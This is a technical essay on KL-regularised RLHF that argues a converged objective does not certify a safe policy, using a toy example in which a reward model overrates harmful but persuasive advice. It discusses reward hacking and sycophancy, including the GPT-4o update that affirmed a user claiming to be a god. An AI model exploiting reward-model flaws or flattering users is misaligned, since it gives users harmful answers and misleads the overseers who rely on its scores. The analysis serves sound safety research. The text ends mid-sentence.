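# Why convergence of KL-regularised RLHF does not show that the resulting policy is safe

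## The RLHF objective and the inference from convergence to safety

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements about which answers are better. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. Most versions also subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the language model's probability distribution over answers has moved from where it started. These versions are called KL-regularised RLHF.

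Training of this kind can converge, meaning that the objective levels off and no small change to the model's parameters improves it noticeably. Convergence does not show that the model will behave well, because the objective reflects what people care about only through a learned approximation, averaged over whichever prompts happened to be in the training set.

### From demonstrations to a learned reward

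The standard RLHF recipe goes back to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022. It starts from a pretrained model, which only continues text. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which correctly completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 but then runs on into dates and stray web-page text. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on prompts paired with good answers until it answers questions in the same way.

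Demonstrations only go so far. They are expensive, and as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, qualities such as harmlessness or tone rarely come with a single correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one. So in the next stage annotators see a prompt $x$ with two responses and pick the better. Write $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that only the difference in scores matters:

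$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Developers choose the reward model's parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula. The reward model is usually itself a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the learned reward.

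Because the formula uses only differences between scores, the data cannot determine their absolute level. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. A learned reward of 3 therefore means that a response is likely to beat one that scores 1 on the same prompt, not that it is good or harmless. If every response to a prompt is bad, the least bad one still gets the highest score.

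In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes InstructGPT's reward as a learned preference score combined with a KL penalty. The RLHF Book notes that the model produced once performance has saturated is often the one users get, so it matters in practice what saturation proves.

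### The objective

Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)}\big[r(x_i,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters, typically billions of numbers, and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the training prompts. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model seen as a probability distribution: $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over responses drawn from the policy, and $r$ is the learned reward, which stays frozen during this stage. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. The KL divergence for a prompt is

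$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree and becomes large when the trained policy puts substantial probability on responses that the reference policy almost never gives. The developer picks a positive coefficient $\beta$, which sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence.

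Liu and colleagues write the outer average over a distribution of prompts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical paper, writes it over a finite training set, as above, which is closer to what a computer can handle.

The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ gives the rate at which $J$ changes with each parameter. A stationary point is a parameter setting $\theta^*$ where every entry of the gradient is zero, so small changes to the parameters do not change $J$ to first order. Training has converged when the parameters reach such a point or come close enough to it.

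Theorists do prove results about convergence. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026), for example, adds a KL penalty (in the opposite direction to the one above) to an alignment objective. For a simple class of policies, it aims to establish a curvature condition of the kind that lets gradient methods reach the global maximum. This condition describes the shape of the objective. But because the field calls a training stage "alignment", readers can easily mistake "alignment converges" for a claim about how the policy behaves.

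### Why there is a penalty, and who still uses it

The reward model learned from annotators' comparisons between particular responses, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats the reference policy as the source of those responses. As training moves the policy away from the reference, the reward model has to score responses that are less and less like the ones it learned from. Liu and colleagues explain that the KL penalty is there because the policy may otherwise drift far from the supervised model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The RLHF Book mentions some crude symptoms, including repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters.

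KL control is older than RLHF for large language models. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, traces it to work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues in 2017. He adds that the first paper to apply RLHF to language models used a controller to raise or lower $\beta$, rather than fixing it, to keep the divergence near a chosen target.

The KL penalty is still the norm with reward models, and the RLHF Book says that most RLHF implementations use it as of 2026. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a deterministic checker, such as a unit test or a theorem prover. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to over-optimisation, and several developers have dropped the penalty for them. By his account, GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement,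 and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. When he and his co-authors trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set $\beta$ to zero. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty, but its best strength varies by domain and it may be unnecessary for mathematics.

Much current effort goes into tasks that a program can check. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits essentially all of its post-training gains to better synthetic tasks and environments, under an optimisation procedure that its developers call unremarkable. But nobody has a program that can check harmlessness in general. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) accepts that the KL penalty slows training and may not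 improve performance, but warns that dropping it risks reward hacking (a policy exploiting inaccuracies in the reward) when the score comes from a reward model or from another language model acting as judge. Most safety training relies on such scores, so the relevant objective is the one with a learned reward and a positive $\beta$.

### One prompt, three responses

As a toy example, suppose a user asks what to do about a persistent pain, and the model has only three possible responses. Response A gives sound advice, response B declines to answer, and response C recommends something dangerous in a warm and confident tone. Each response has a true utility, meaning how good or bad it is, including any harm. Nobody observes true utility in full in real systems, but here we stipulate it.

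| Response | Reference probability | True utility | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: helpful | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| B: refusal | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: harmful but persuasive | 0.01 | −10 | 3 |

The reward model's scores are exactly right for A and B but badly wrong for C. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they give C an 88% chance of beating A in a comparison, while the true utilities give it a chance of about 1 in 60,000.

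Ordinary testing could easily miss an error this large. If developers draw pairs of responses from the reference policy, only about one pair in fifty compares C with a different response. Among all pairs in which the two responses differ, this reward model still ranks 96% correctly. Annotators could also plausibly reward a pleasing manner. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic, to the point of affirming a user who claimed to be a god. The RLHF Book observes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive or confident.

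Before any reinforcement learning, the reference policy has an average learned reward of 0.825 and an average true utility of 0.695. A policy that always gave A would have a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.60) \approx 0.51$ nats from the reference, and one that always gave C would have a divergence of $\log(1/0.01) \approx 4.61$ nats. The penalty is therefore much larger for always giving C, but whether it is large enough to keep C rare depends on $\beta$ and on the learned reward. The policy that best balances learned reward against the penalty, called the regularised optimum, has an exact formula.

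### Five steps from a zero gradient to a safe model

Few people would defend the inference from convergence to safety if someone wrote it out in full. Written out, it runs like this:

1. The gradient is zero, so the policy is the optimum of the objective.
2. The code optimises the objective as written.
3. High learned reward means high true utility.
4. Good behaviour on the training prompts carries over to deployment.
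5. A high average means that harm is rare enough.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the objective is strictly concave in the policy's probabilities, so it has a single peak, and a point where the gradient with respect to those probabilities is zero must be the unique maximiser. But training adjusts the parameters of the neural network that produces the probabilities, and the objective may not have a single peak as a function of those parameters.

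The same paper notes that PPO and related algorithms optimise surrogates that approximate the objective, then sets such implementation details aside. That is reasonable in a theory paper, but someone vouching for a particular model cannot ignore them, because the gradient that vanished is that of the function the software computed, which may differ from the objective.

Most of the worry in the literature is about the claim concerning learned reward. Ackermann and colleagues distinguish the objective developers want, average true reward, from the one they can compute, average proxy reward. Training follows the gradient of the proxy. In the three-response example, the two rewards match perfectly on A and B, so a policy that produced only those responses would not reveal a problem.

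In deployment, a converged policy may also meet prompts that were not used in training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* distinguishes the population objective, an average over all the prompts that might arise, from the empirical objective, which developers estimate from finitely many prompts and sampled responses. A zero gradient of the empirical objective concerns only the prompts in that sample, and the policy's behaviour on other prompts depends on how the network generalises.

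Average utility can be misleading even if the rest of the argument holds. The reference policy in the example has an average true utility well above zero, yet it gives the dangerous answer in one of every hundred responses. Over a million conversations, about 10,000 people would receive harmful medical advice. That rate might be acceptable in some applications, but a developer could not determine it from the average alone.

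The conclusion needs all five steps. If one fails, the argument fails, and any confidence in the model has to come from something other than convergence. A failed step does not show that the policy is dangerous, since plenty of models trained this way are probably fine on most prompts.

### What a certificate would have to deliver

A certificate is a checkable fact from which a stated bound on behaviour follows under stated assumptions. For safety, the bound might take this form:

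$$P_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,u(x,y) \le -c\,\big] \le \delta$$

This means that, for prompts drawn from the deployment distribution $D$, the policy gives a response with true utility $u$ of $-c$ or worse with probability at most $\delta$. Somebody has to choose $c$, the level of harm that counts, and $\delta$, the tolerable rate. With $c=5$ and $\delta=0.001$, the reference policy in the example already fails if users send only that prompt, since it gives C at ten times the tolerable rate.

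The certificate must start from a fact that developers can check, which rules out "the policy has high true utility". It must also state its assumptions, because they have to cover whatever the check leaves out. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) tracks the object each theory controls, the assumptions under which that control is valid, and the phenomena the theory leaves out. For a vanishing gradient, the object is the slope of $J$ at one setting of the parameters, and the phenomena left out include true utility and the deployment distribution. If the true utility of C changed from −10 to +10, so that the dangerous advice became highly beneficial, but the learned rewards stayed the same, $J$ and its gradient would stay the same at every setting of the parameters.

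## What a vanishing gradient establishes

The first step of the inference is to conclude from a zero gradient that the policy is optimal. This is sound if every response has its own adjustable parameter, but not when responses share parameters, as they do in a neural network. Real training also ends with a small gradient, not a zero one, which is even weaker evidence that the policy is optimal.

### One parameter per response

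Take a single prompt and give each response $y$ its own parameter $\theta_y$, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_z e^{\theta_z}}$$

Raising one logit makes that response more probable and all the others less so. Define the penalised reward of a response as

$$g(y) = r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

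If the policy gives a response more often than the reference policy does, the logarithm is positive and the response loses some of its reward. If the policy gives it less often, the response gets a bonus. The objective $J$ is the average of $g$ over the policy's responses.

A small change in $\theta_y$ affects $J$ in two ways. It shifts the probabilities, and it changes $g$ itself, which contains $\log \pi$. The second effect averages out to zero because the probabilities always sum to one:

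$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(z)}{\partial \theta_y} = \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_y}\sum_z \pi(z) = 0$$

For the first effect, differentiating the softmax gives $\partial\pi(z)/\partial\theta_y = \pi(z)\big(\mathbb{1}[z=y]-\pi(y)\big)$, where $\mathbb{1}[z=y]$ equals 1 if $z$ and $y$ are the same response and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $g(z)$ and summing over all responses leaves

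$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(g(y) - J\big)$$

Gradient ascent raises the logit of any response whose penalised reward is above average, at a rate proportional to how often the policy already gives that response.

If the logits are finite, every probability is positive, so a component of the gradient is zero only if $g(y) = J$. The whole gradient is therefore zero only if all responses have the same penalised reward. Solving for $\pi$ gives $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the regularised optimum. No other policy with finite logits has a zero gradient, so the first step holds in this setting.

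The condition that logits are finite matters because the gradient can also vanish at policies that never give some responses. As a logit falls towards minus infinity, $\pi(y)$ and the corresponding gradient component both go to zero, however high the penalised reward. The gradient would therefore also be zero for a policy that never gave C and had equal penalised rewards for A and B, or for one that always gave C. With three responses, there are seven policies with zero gradient, one for each non-empty set of responses a policy could give. Six of them require infinite logits, which training never reaches, but a policy can come arbitrarily close to them, with an arbitrarily small gradient.

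### Shared parameters

A language model has no separate logit for each complete response. Each parameter of the network affects many responses to many prompts at once. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)}\Big[\big(g(x_i,y) - J_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x_i)\Big]$$

where $J_i$ is the average penalised reward on prompt $x_i$. The last factor records how a small change to each parameter would alter the log-probability of the response. For any prompt it averages to zero over the policy's own responses, so each entry of the gradient is a covariance between penalised reward and the effect of one parameter.

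A zero gradient therefore means that penalised reward is uncorrelated with the change in log-probability that any small parameter change would produce. Some responses may still have a much higher penalised reward than others, but no small parameter change would favour them on balance. The formula also averages over prompts, so the harm a change would do on one prompt can cancel its benefit on another.

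The three-response example shows how badly this can go. Set $\beta = 0.5$ and suppose the network has a single parameter $t$. Starting from the reference policy's logits, it adds $t$ to the logit of A and subtracts $t$ from the logit of C, leaving B alone. The gradient is then zero at three values of $t$:

| $t$ | Probability of C | Objective $J$ | Type of stationary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.2% | 0.859 | highest peak |
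| −2.09 | 15% | 0.623 | bottom of the valley |
| −4.84 | 76% | 0.823 | lower peak |

Gradient ascent from the reference policy ($t=0$) climbs to the first of these. From $t=-3$ it climbs to the third, where the model recommends something dangerous about three-quarters of the time. Both runs converge, but neither reaches the 1.127 that a policy with separate logits could achieve. A network with billions of parameters can move in far more directions than this one, so it is probably less likely to get stuck at a suboptimal point, but a zero gradient does not show that it has avoided one.

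Saddle points, where the objective rises in some directions and falls in others, are just as easy to construct. Suppose the network adds the product $uv$ of two parameters to the logit of C, and training starts from the reference policy at $u=v=0$, where raising C's logit would increase the objective. The derivative with respect to each parameter is proportional to the other parameter, so both derivatives are zero and exact gradient ascent would never leave the starting point. Yet raising $u$ and $v$ together would increase the objective, and raising one while lowering the other would decrease it. Products of parameters are common in neural networks because each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights.

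### When every stationary point is a global optimum

Under strong enough assumptions, none of these traps exist. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove the most complete result of this kind. They assume:

- The true reward of every response is available during training, so no reward model has to be learned.
- The true reward is linear in known features. A fixed function $\phi(x,y)$ describes each prompt and response with $d$ numbers, and the reward is $\langle\theta^*,\phi(x,y)\rangle$, a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights $\theta^*$.
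- The policy has the matching form $\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle}$. They set $\beta$ to 1, which loses nothing, because dividing the rewards by $\beta$ has the same effect.
- The features and the weights are bounded in size.

The second and third assumptions together put the regularised optimum inside the policy class, at $\theta=\theta^*$. The gradient on a set $S$ of training prompts then simplifies to

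$$\nabla_\theta J_S(\theta) = V_S(\theta)\,(\theta^* - \theta)$$

where $V_S(\theta)$ is the covariance matrix of the features under the current policy, averaged over the training prompts.

If the gradient is zero, then $(\theta^*-\theta)^\top V_S(\theta)(\theta^*-\theta)$ is also zero. This expression is an average of variances, so each variance must be zero. On every training prompt, the scores $\langle\theta^*,\phi\rangle$ and $\langle\theta,\phi\rangle$ then differ by the same amount for all responses. Adding a constant to the scores does not change a softmax, so the two policies agree on every training prompt. Every stationary point of the training objective is therefore a global maximum.

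The one-parameter policy above has the form that this proof requires, with a single feature equal to 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The example breaks only the assumption about the reward, because no multiple of that feature, even with a constant added, produces the scores 1, 0.5 and 3. That mismatch is enough to create a second peak where C has a probability of 76%.

Agreement on the training prompts does not yet mean that $\theta$ equals $\theta^*$, and the policies could differ elsewhere. To rule this out, Li and colleagues add a condition that the features vary in every direction. The covariance matrix, averaged over all prompts, must have no eigenvalue below some $\sigma>0$, whatever the value of $\theta$. Write $K$ for the bound on the length of a feature vector, $D$ for the bound on the length of $\theta^*$, and $R=3D$. Then, with probability at least $1-\rho$, $\theta^*$ is the only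 stationary point within distance $R$ of the origin, provided that the number of prompts satisfies

$$n > \frac{128K^4}{\sigma^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\rho} + d\,\log\frac{432RK^5}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This condition is hard to meet. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix sum to at most $K^2$, so $\sigma$ is at most $K^2/d$. With 100 features, $K=D=1$ and $\rho=0.05$, meeting the condition takes more than two billion prompts even when $\sigma$ is that large. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so far fewer prompts may be enough in practice.

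Li and colleagues accept that real prompts often do not cover the whole feature space, so they also prove results under a weaker assumption, that whatever part of a feature vector the training prompts miss shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. Under this assumption, the shortfall from the best policy, now averaged over all prompts, is of order $n^{-1/2}$ at any stationary point, up to logarithmic factors. The shortfall is of order $T^{-1/4}+n^{-1/2}$ after $T$ steps of gradient ascent, and of order $T^{-1/8}+n^{-1/2}$ after $T$ steps of stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one randomly chosen prompt per step.

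These rates are slow. For the optimisation error to shrink as fast as the sampling error, gradient ascent needs $n^2$ steps and the stochastic version needs $n^4$. With 10,000 prompts, that is 100 million and $10^{16}$ steps, if we ignore the constants. The bounds also apply to the parameters with the smallest gradient during training, whereas practitioners normally keep the last ones. Because these are upper bounds, actual convergence may be faster, and the paper's simulations, with 24 and 32 features, show the predicted dependence on $n$.

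The theorem cannot support a claim about safety when the reward is learned, because its first assumption is that high reward means high true utility. In their impact statement, Li and colleagues similarly warn that their bounds may miss risks when human preferences are complex and non-linear, and that people could underestimate alignment errors if they use the guarantees in safety-critical settings without allowing for a misspecified reward. They add that a stable algorithm will pass biases in the training data on to the deployed model.

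Other convergence proofs rely on similar restrictions. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) also studies softmax policies that are linear in fixed features, and observes that the KL-regularised objective is not globally concave. It proves convergence for exact gradient ascent from the reference policy by showing that the parameters stay in a limited region where the objective is well behaved. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) studies a related objective.

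### A convergence proof for online alignment

*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* covers a method in which the policy repeatedly generates pairs of responses, annotators mark the better one in each pair, and the policy learns from their choices. The original objective has the right curvature only while $\beta$ times the distance from the starting point stays below about 0.174. For that objective, the paper proves convergence to a near-stationary point and states that this does not imply global optimality.

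The remedy is the opposite-direction penalty mentioned earlier, $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which averages over the reference policy's responses rather than the trained policy's. The paper calls its version "reverse" KL, but other authors use that name for the opposite direction, so the formula is more reliable than the name for telling which direction is meant. If a policy gives C half the time and otherwise follows the reference policy, the usual divergence is 1.61 nats and this one is 0.64. The added penalty mainly penalises a policy for dropping responses that the reference policy gives, and penalises it less for taking up a response that the reference policy rarely gives.

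That direction helps the proof because, for policies whose scores are linear in the parameters, the curvature of the penalty is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the policy changes when the parameters change. With a large enough $\gamma$, this curvature outweighs the unfavourable curvature of the original objective. Over a bounded set of parameters, the new objective then has a single maximum, and the number of samples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of it grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$.

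The proof assumes that the Fisher matrix stays bounded away from zero and that the gradient changes slowly. The other assumptions imply a bound on how fast the gradient changes, but it is too loose to give a useful convergence rate, so the paper assumes a tighter one. The peak is also that of the modified objective, although the paper bounds how far it can be from the original objective's peak.

The experiments closest to these assumptions train only the last layer of a language model. At the largest $\gamma$ tested, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the dataset's chosen answer to Llama-3 8B's in 59% of comparisons and to Qwen 0.5B's in 83%. The penalty raised the two models' win rates, but only to 13% and 3% respectively. Even where the theory fits best, a guarantee of maximising the objective did not lead to answers that an outside judge usually preferred.

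### Small gradients far from the optimum

The discussion so far has assumed that the gradient is exactly zero. In practice, people decide that training is finished when the gradient is small or a training curve is flat.

Return to the version of the example with one logit per response, where the regularised optimum is the only stationary point, and keep $\beta=0.5$. Suppose that an earlier round of training has made C very rare. The policy gives it with probability one in a million and splits the rest between A (80.7%) and B (19.3%), so that those two have equal penalised rewards. The objective is then about 0.852. The penalised reward of C is

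$$g(C) = 3 - 0.5\,\log\frac{0.000001}{0.01} \approx 7.61$$

The learned reward supplies 3 of this, and the other 4.61 is a bonus because C is now 10,000 times rarer than under the reference policy. The objective strongly favours more of C. Yet the gradient component for C is

$$0.000001 \times (7.61 - 0.85) \approx 0.000007$$

and the other two components are smaller still. A developer who stopped once every component had fallen below 0.00001 would stop here.

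The best possible objective value is 1.127, so this policy falls about 0.28 short. A formula in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) confirms the figure. For any policy $\pi$, the shortfall from the optimum $\pi^*$ is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

averaged over prompts. Here the divergence is 0.55 nats, and half of that is 0.275.

If training continued, C would eventually recover. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, its probability would take roughly 50,000 steps to double, and after 100,000 steps it would still be only about 0.002%. But growth accelerates as the probability rises, because the gradient component is proportional to the probability. C would reach its share at the regularised optimum, about 42%, before step 110,000. The learning curve would look flat for almost the entire run.

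Stopping on this plateau would be lucky, because the stalled policy has an average true utility of about 0.90, compared with 0.695 for the reference policy, and more optimisation would make it worse. But the developer cannot tell from the small gradient which kind of plateau this is. A policy that gives A and B one time in a million each, and C otherwise, recommends something dangerous in practically every conversation, yet no component of its gradient exceeds 0.000014 in size. Judged by gradient size, it is almost as close to convergence as the stalled policy, which hardly ever recommends anything dangerous.

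This does not contradict the result of Li and colleagues, even though the example meets their assumptions if we treat the learned reward as the true one. They point out in a footnote that equal values at all stationary points do not imply the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which would require

$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,\big(J(\theta^*) - J(\theta)\big)$$

for some fixed $\mu>0$. When this inequality holds with a reasonable $\mu$, a small gradient does mean a small shortfall. At the stalled policy, $\mu$ could be no larger than about $10^{-10}$. Their own bound on the shortfall divides the size of the gradient by the smallest positive eigenvalue of the feature covariance, which is also around one in a million here, so the bound remains true but has no practical content.

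The problem is worse in real training, because developers estimate the gradient from sampled responses. If they draw 100,000 responses from the stalled policy, there is a 90% chance that C never appears. In that case, the reward model's score for C has no effect on the estimated gradient.

### Low reward variance

A vanishing gradient does not require such extreme probabilities. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the gradient for a prompt is small whenever the policy's likely responses all earn nearly the same reward. For rewards between −1 and 1 and no KL penalty, they show that

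$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,s(x)\,\big(\mathrm{SD}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big)^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response in tokens, $s(x)$ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, and SD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses. Cutting the standard deviation by a factor of 1,000 cuts the bound by a factor of 100. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so the gradient is as small when the likely responses are all equally bad as when they are all equally good.

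The same thing happens under PPO. Razin and colleagues show that the gradient of its surrogate objective stays close to the ordinary one as long as the policy has not moved far within the current round of updates. Optimisers that rescale the gradient do not solve the problem, because they rescale the total over a batch of prompts, and a prompt with low reward variance still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. An average over the batch can therefore look healthy while training makes no progress on some prompts.

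Razin and colleagues measured how often this occurs on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts on which the pretrained model's reward was low on average and barely varied. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards on those prompts much less than on others. On NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, the pretrained model often continued the text instead of answering. Reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly and adding a bonus for varied outputs all failed to improve on 0.10.

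Reinforcement learning can fail in this way even when it does not have to find good answers by sampling from a huge number of possible texts. The same group showed this in small classification tasks, where they could compute the exact gradient by checking the reward of every label. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several labels for each example, and then, for some examples, rewarded only a label outside that set. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised learning reached one quickly. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as $1/\mathrm{SD}^2$, compared with $\log(1/\mathrm{SD})$ for supervised learning.

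A small amount of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning largely remedied the problem. On NarrativeQA, fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled prompts, for 40% of the usual number of steps, was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after the full supervised stage. Standard RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning, so it probably avoids the worst of these plateaus. The experiments used small models and did not use rewards learned from human feedback, so they do not show how common the problem is in current systems.

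Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) later brought the result closer to ordinary RLHF in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* by including the KL penalty. They prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward, whether learned or true, by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the learned reward under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Because a gradient that starts small could still grow quickly, they also show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient stays small for a long time.

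People usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while their variance depends on the gaps between them. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still give nearly equal scores to all the responses that the policy is likely to produce. For policies with one logit per response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise it quickly if that model gives a very high score to a single good response.

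An experiment on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, tested how a reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores affect training, using a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. It compared six reward models. Five were trained on different mixtures of data, and the sixth was made by compressing the stand-in's scores without changing their order. The sixth was therefore perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.11. The other five ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs correctly on the policy's own responses, with variances from 0.31 to 0.63. The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the experiment, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28.

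In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training directly on the stand-in for the true reward. The advantage did not always last, since the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could then fall. Accuracy still has value, as Razin and colleagues found that accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true reward with less divergence from the initial policy. But a flat curve is hard to interpret even when the reward model is excellent. The policy may have little left to gain, or its likely responses may score too similarly for training to separate them.

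Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model can train one language model quickly and barely change another. Razin and colleagues prove this with a reward model that gives a high score to one good response and the same low score to everything else. A policy learns fast if it sometimes produces the good response, but if it practically never does, its responses all get the same low score and it has almost no gradient to learn from. More generally, when a model avoids sampling some behaviour, training loses the gradient that could reinforce or correct that behaviour.

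## What the exact optimum looks like, and how implementations change it

Even if training avoids every trap of this kind and reaches the exact regularised optimum, the policy can still be dangerous, because that optimum is only the reference policy reweighted by the learned reward. Many implementations also follow the gradient of a different penalty from the one in the objective. In the three-response example, a widely used version makes the dangerous answer much more common.

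### The closed form and the shortfall

For a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_z \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

Setting the gradient to zero with one logit per response already led to this formula. To show that $\pi^*$ beats every other policy, solve the definition for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$, and substitute it into the objective:

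$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The reference policy cancels, and $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative. Because $\log t \le t-1$,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} \le \sum_y \big(\pi^*(y)-\pi(y)\big) = 0$$

with equality only when the two policies agree. So $\pi^*$ is the unique maximiser and its value is $\beta\log Z$, which proves the earlier formula for the shortfall, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives essentially this proof and adds a consequence for real networks. Maximising $J$ over the policies that a network can represent means finding the one with the smallest divergence from $\pi^*$.

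Neither formula includes true utility, so a developer who proved the shortfall was zero would still need to know how the reward and the reference policy relate to harm.

The identity also means that scoring well on the objective and sampling from $\pi^*$ are the same task. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this equivalence to study methods that steer a model while it generates text. The simplest such method needs no training. It draws responses from the reference policy and keeps each one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. In the three-response example with $\beta=0.5$, suppose the acceptance rates are scaled so that C is always kept. Out of 10,000 draws, about 6,000 are A, 3,900 are B and 100 are C. The method keeps about 110 A responses, 26 B responses and all 100 C responses, so 42% of the responses kept are C.

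The exact optimum at $\beta=0.5$ is A 0.465, B 0.111 and C 0.423. A larger $\beta$ helps, but not enough:

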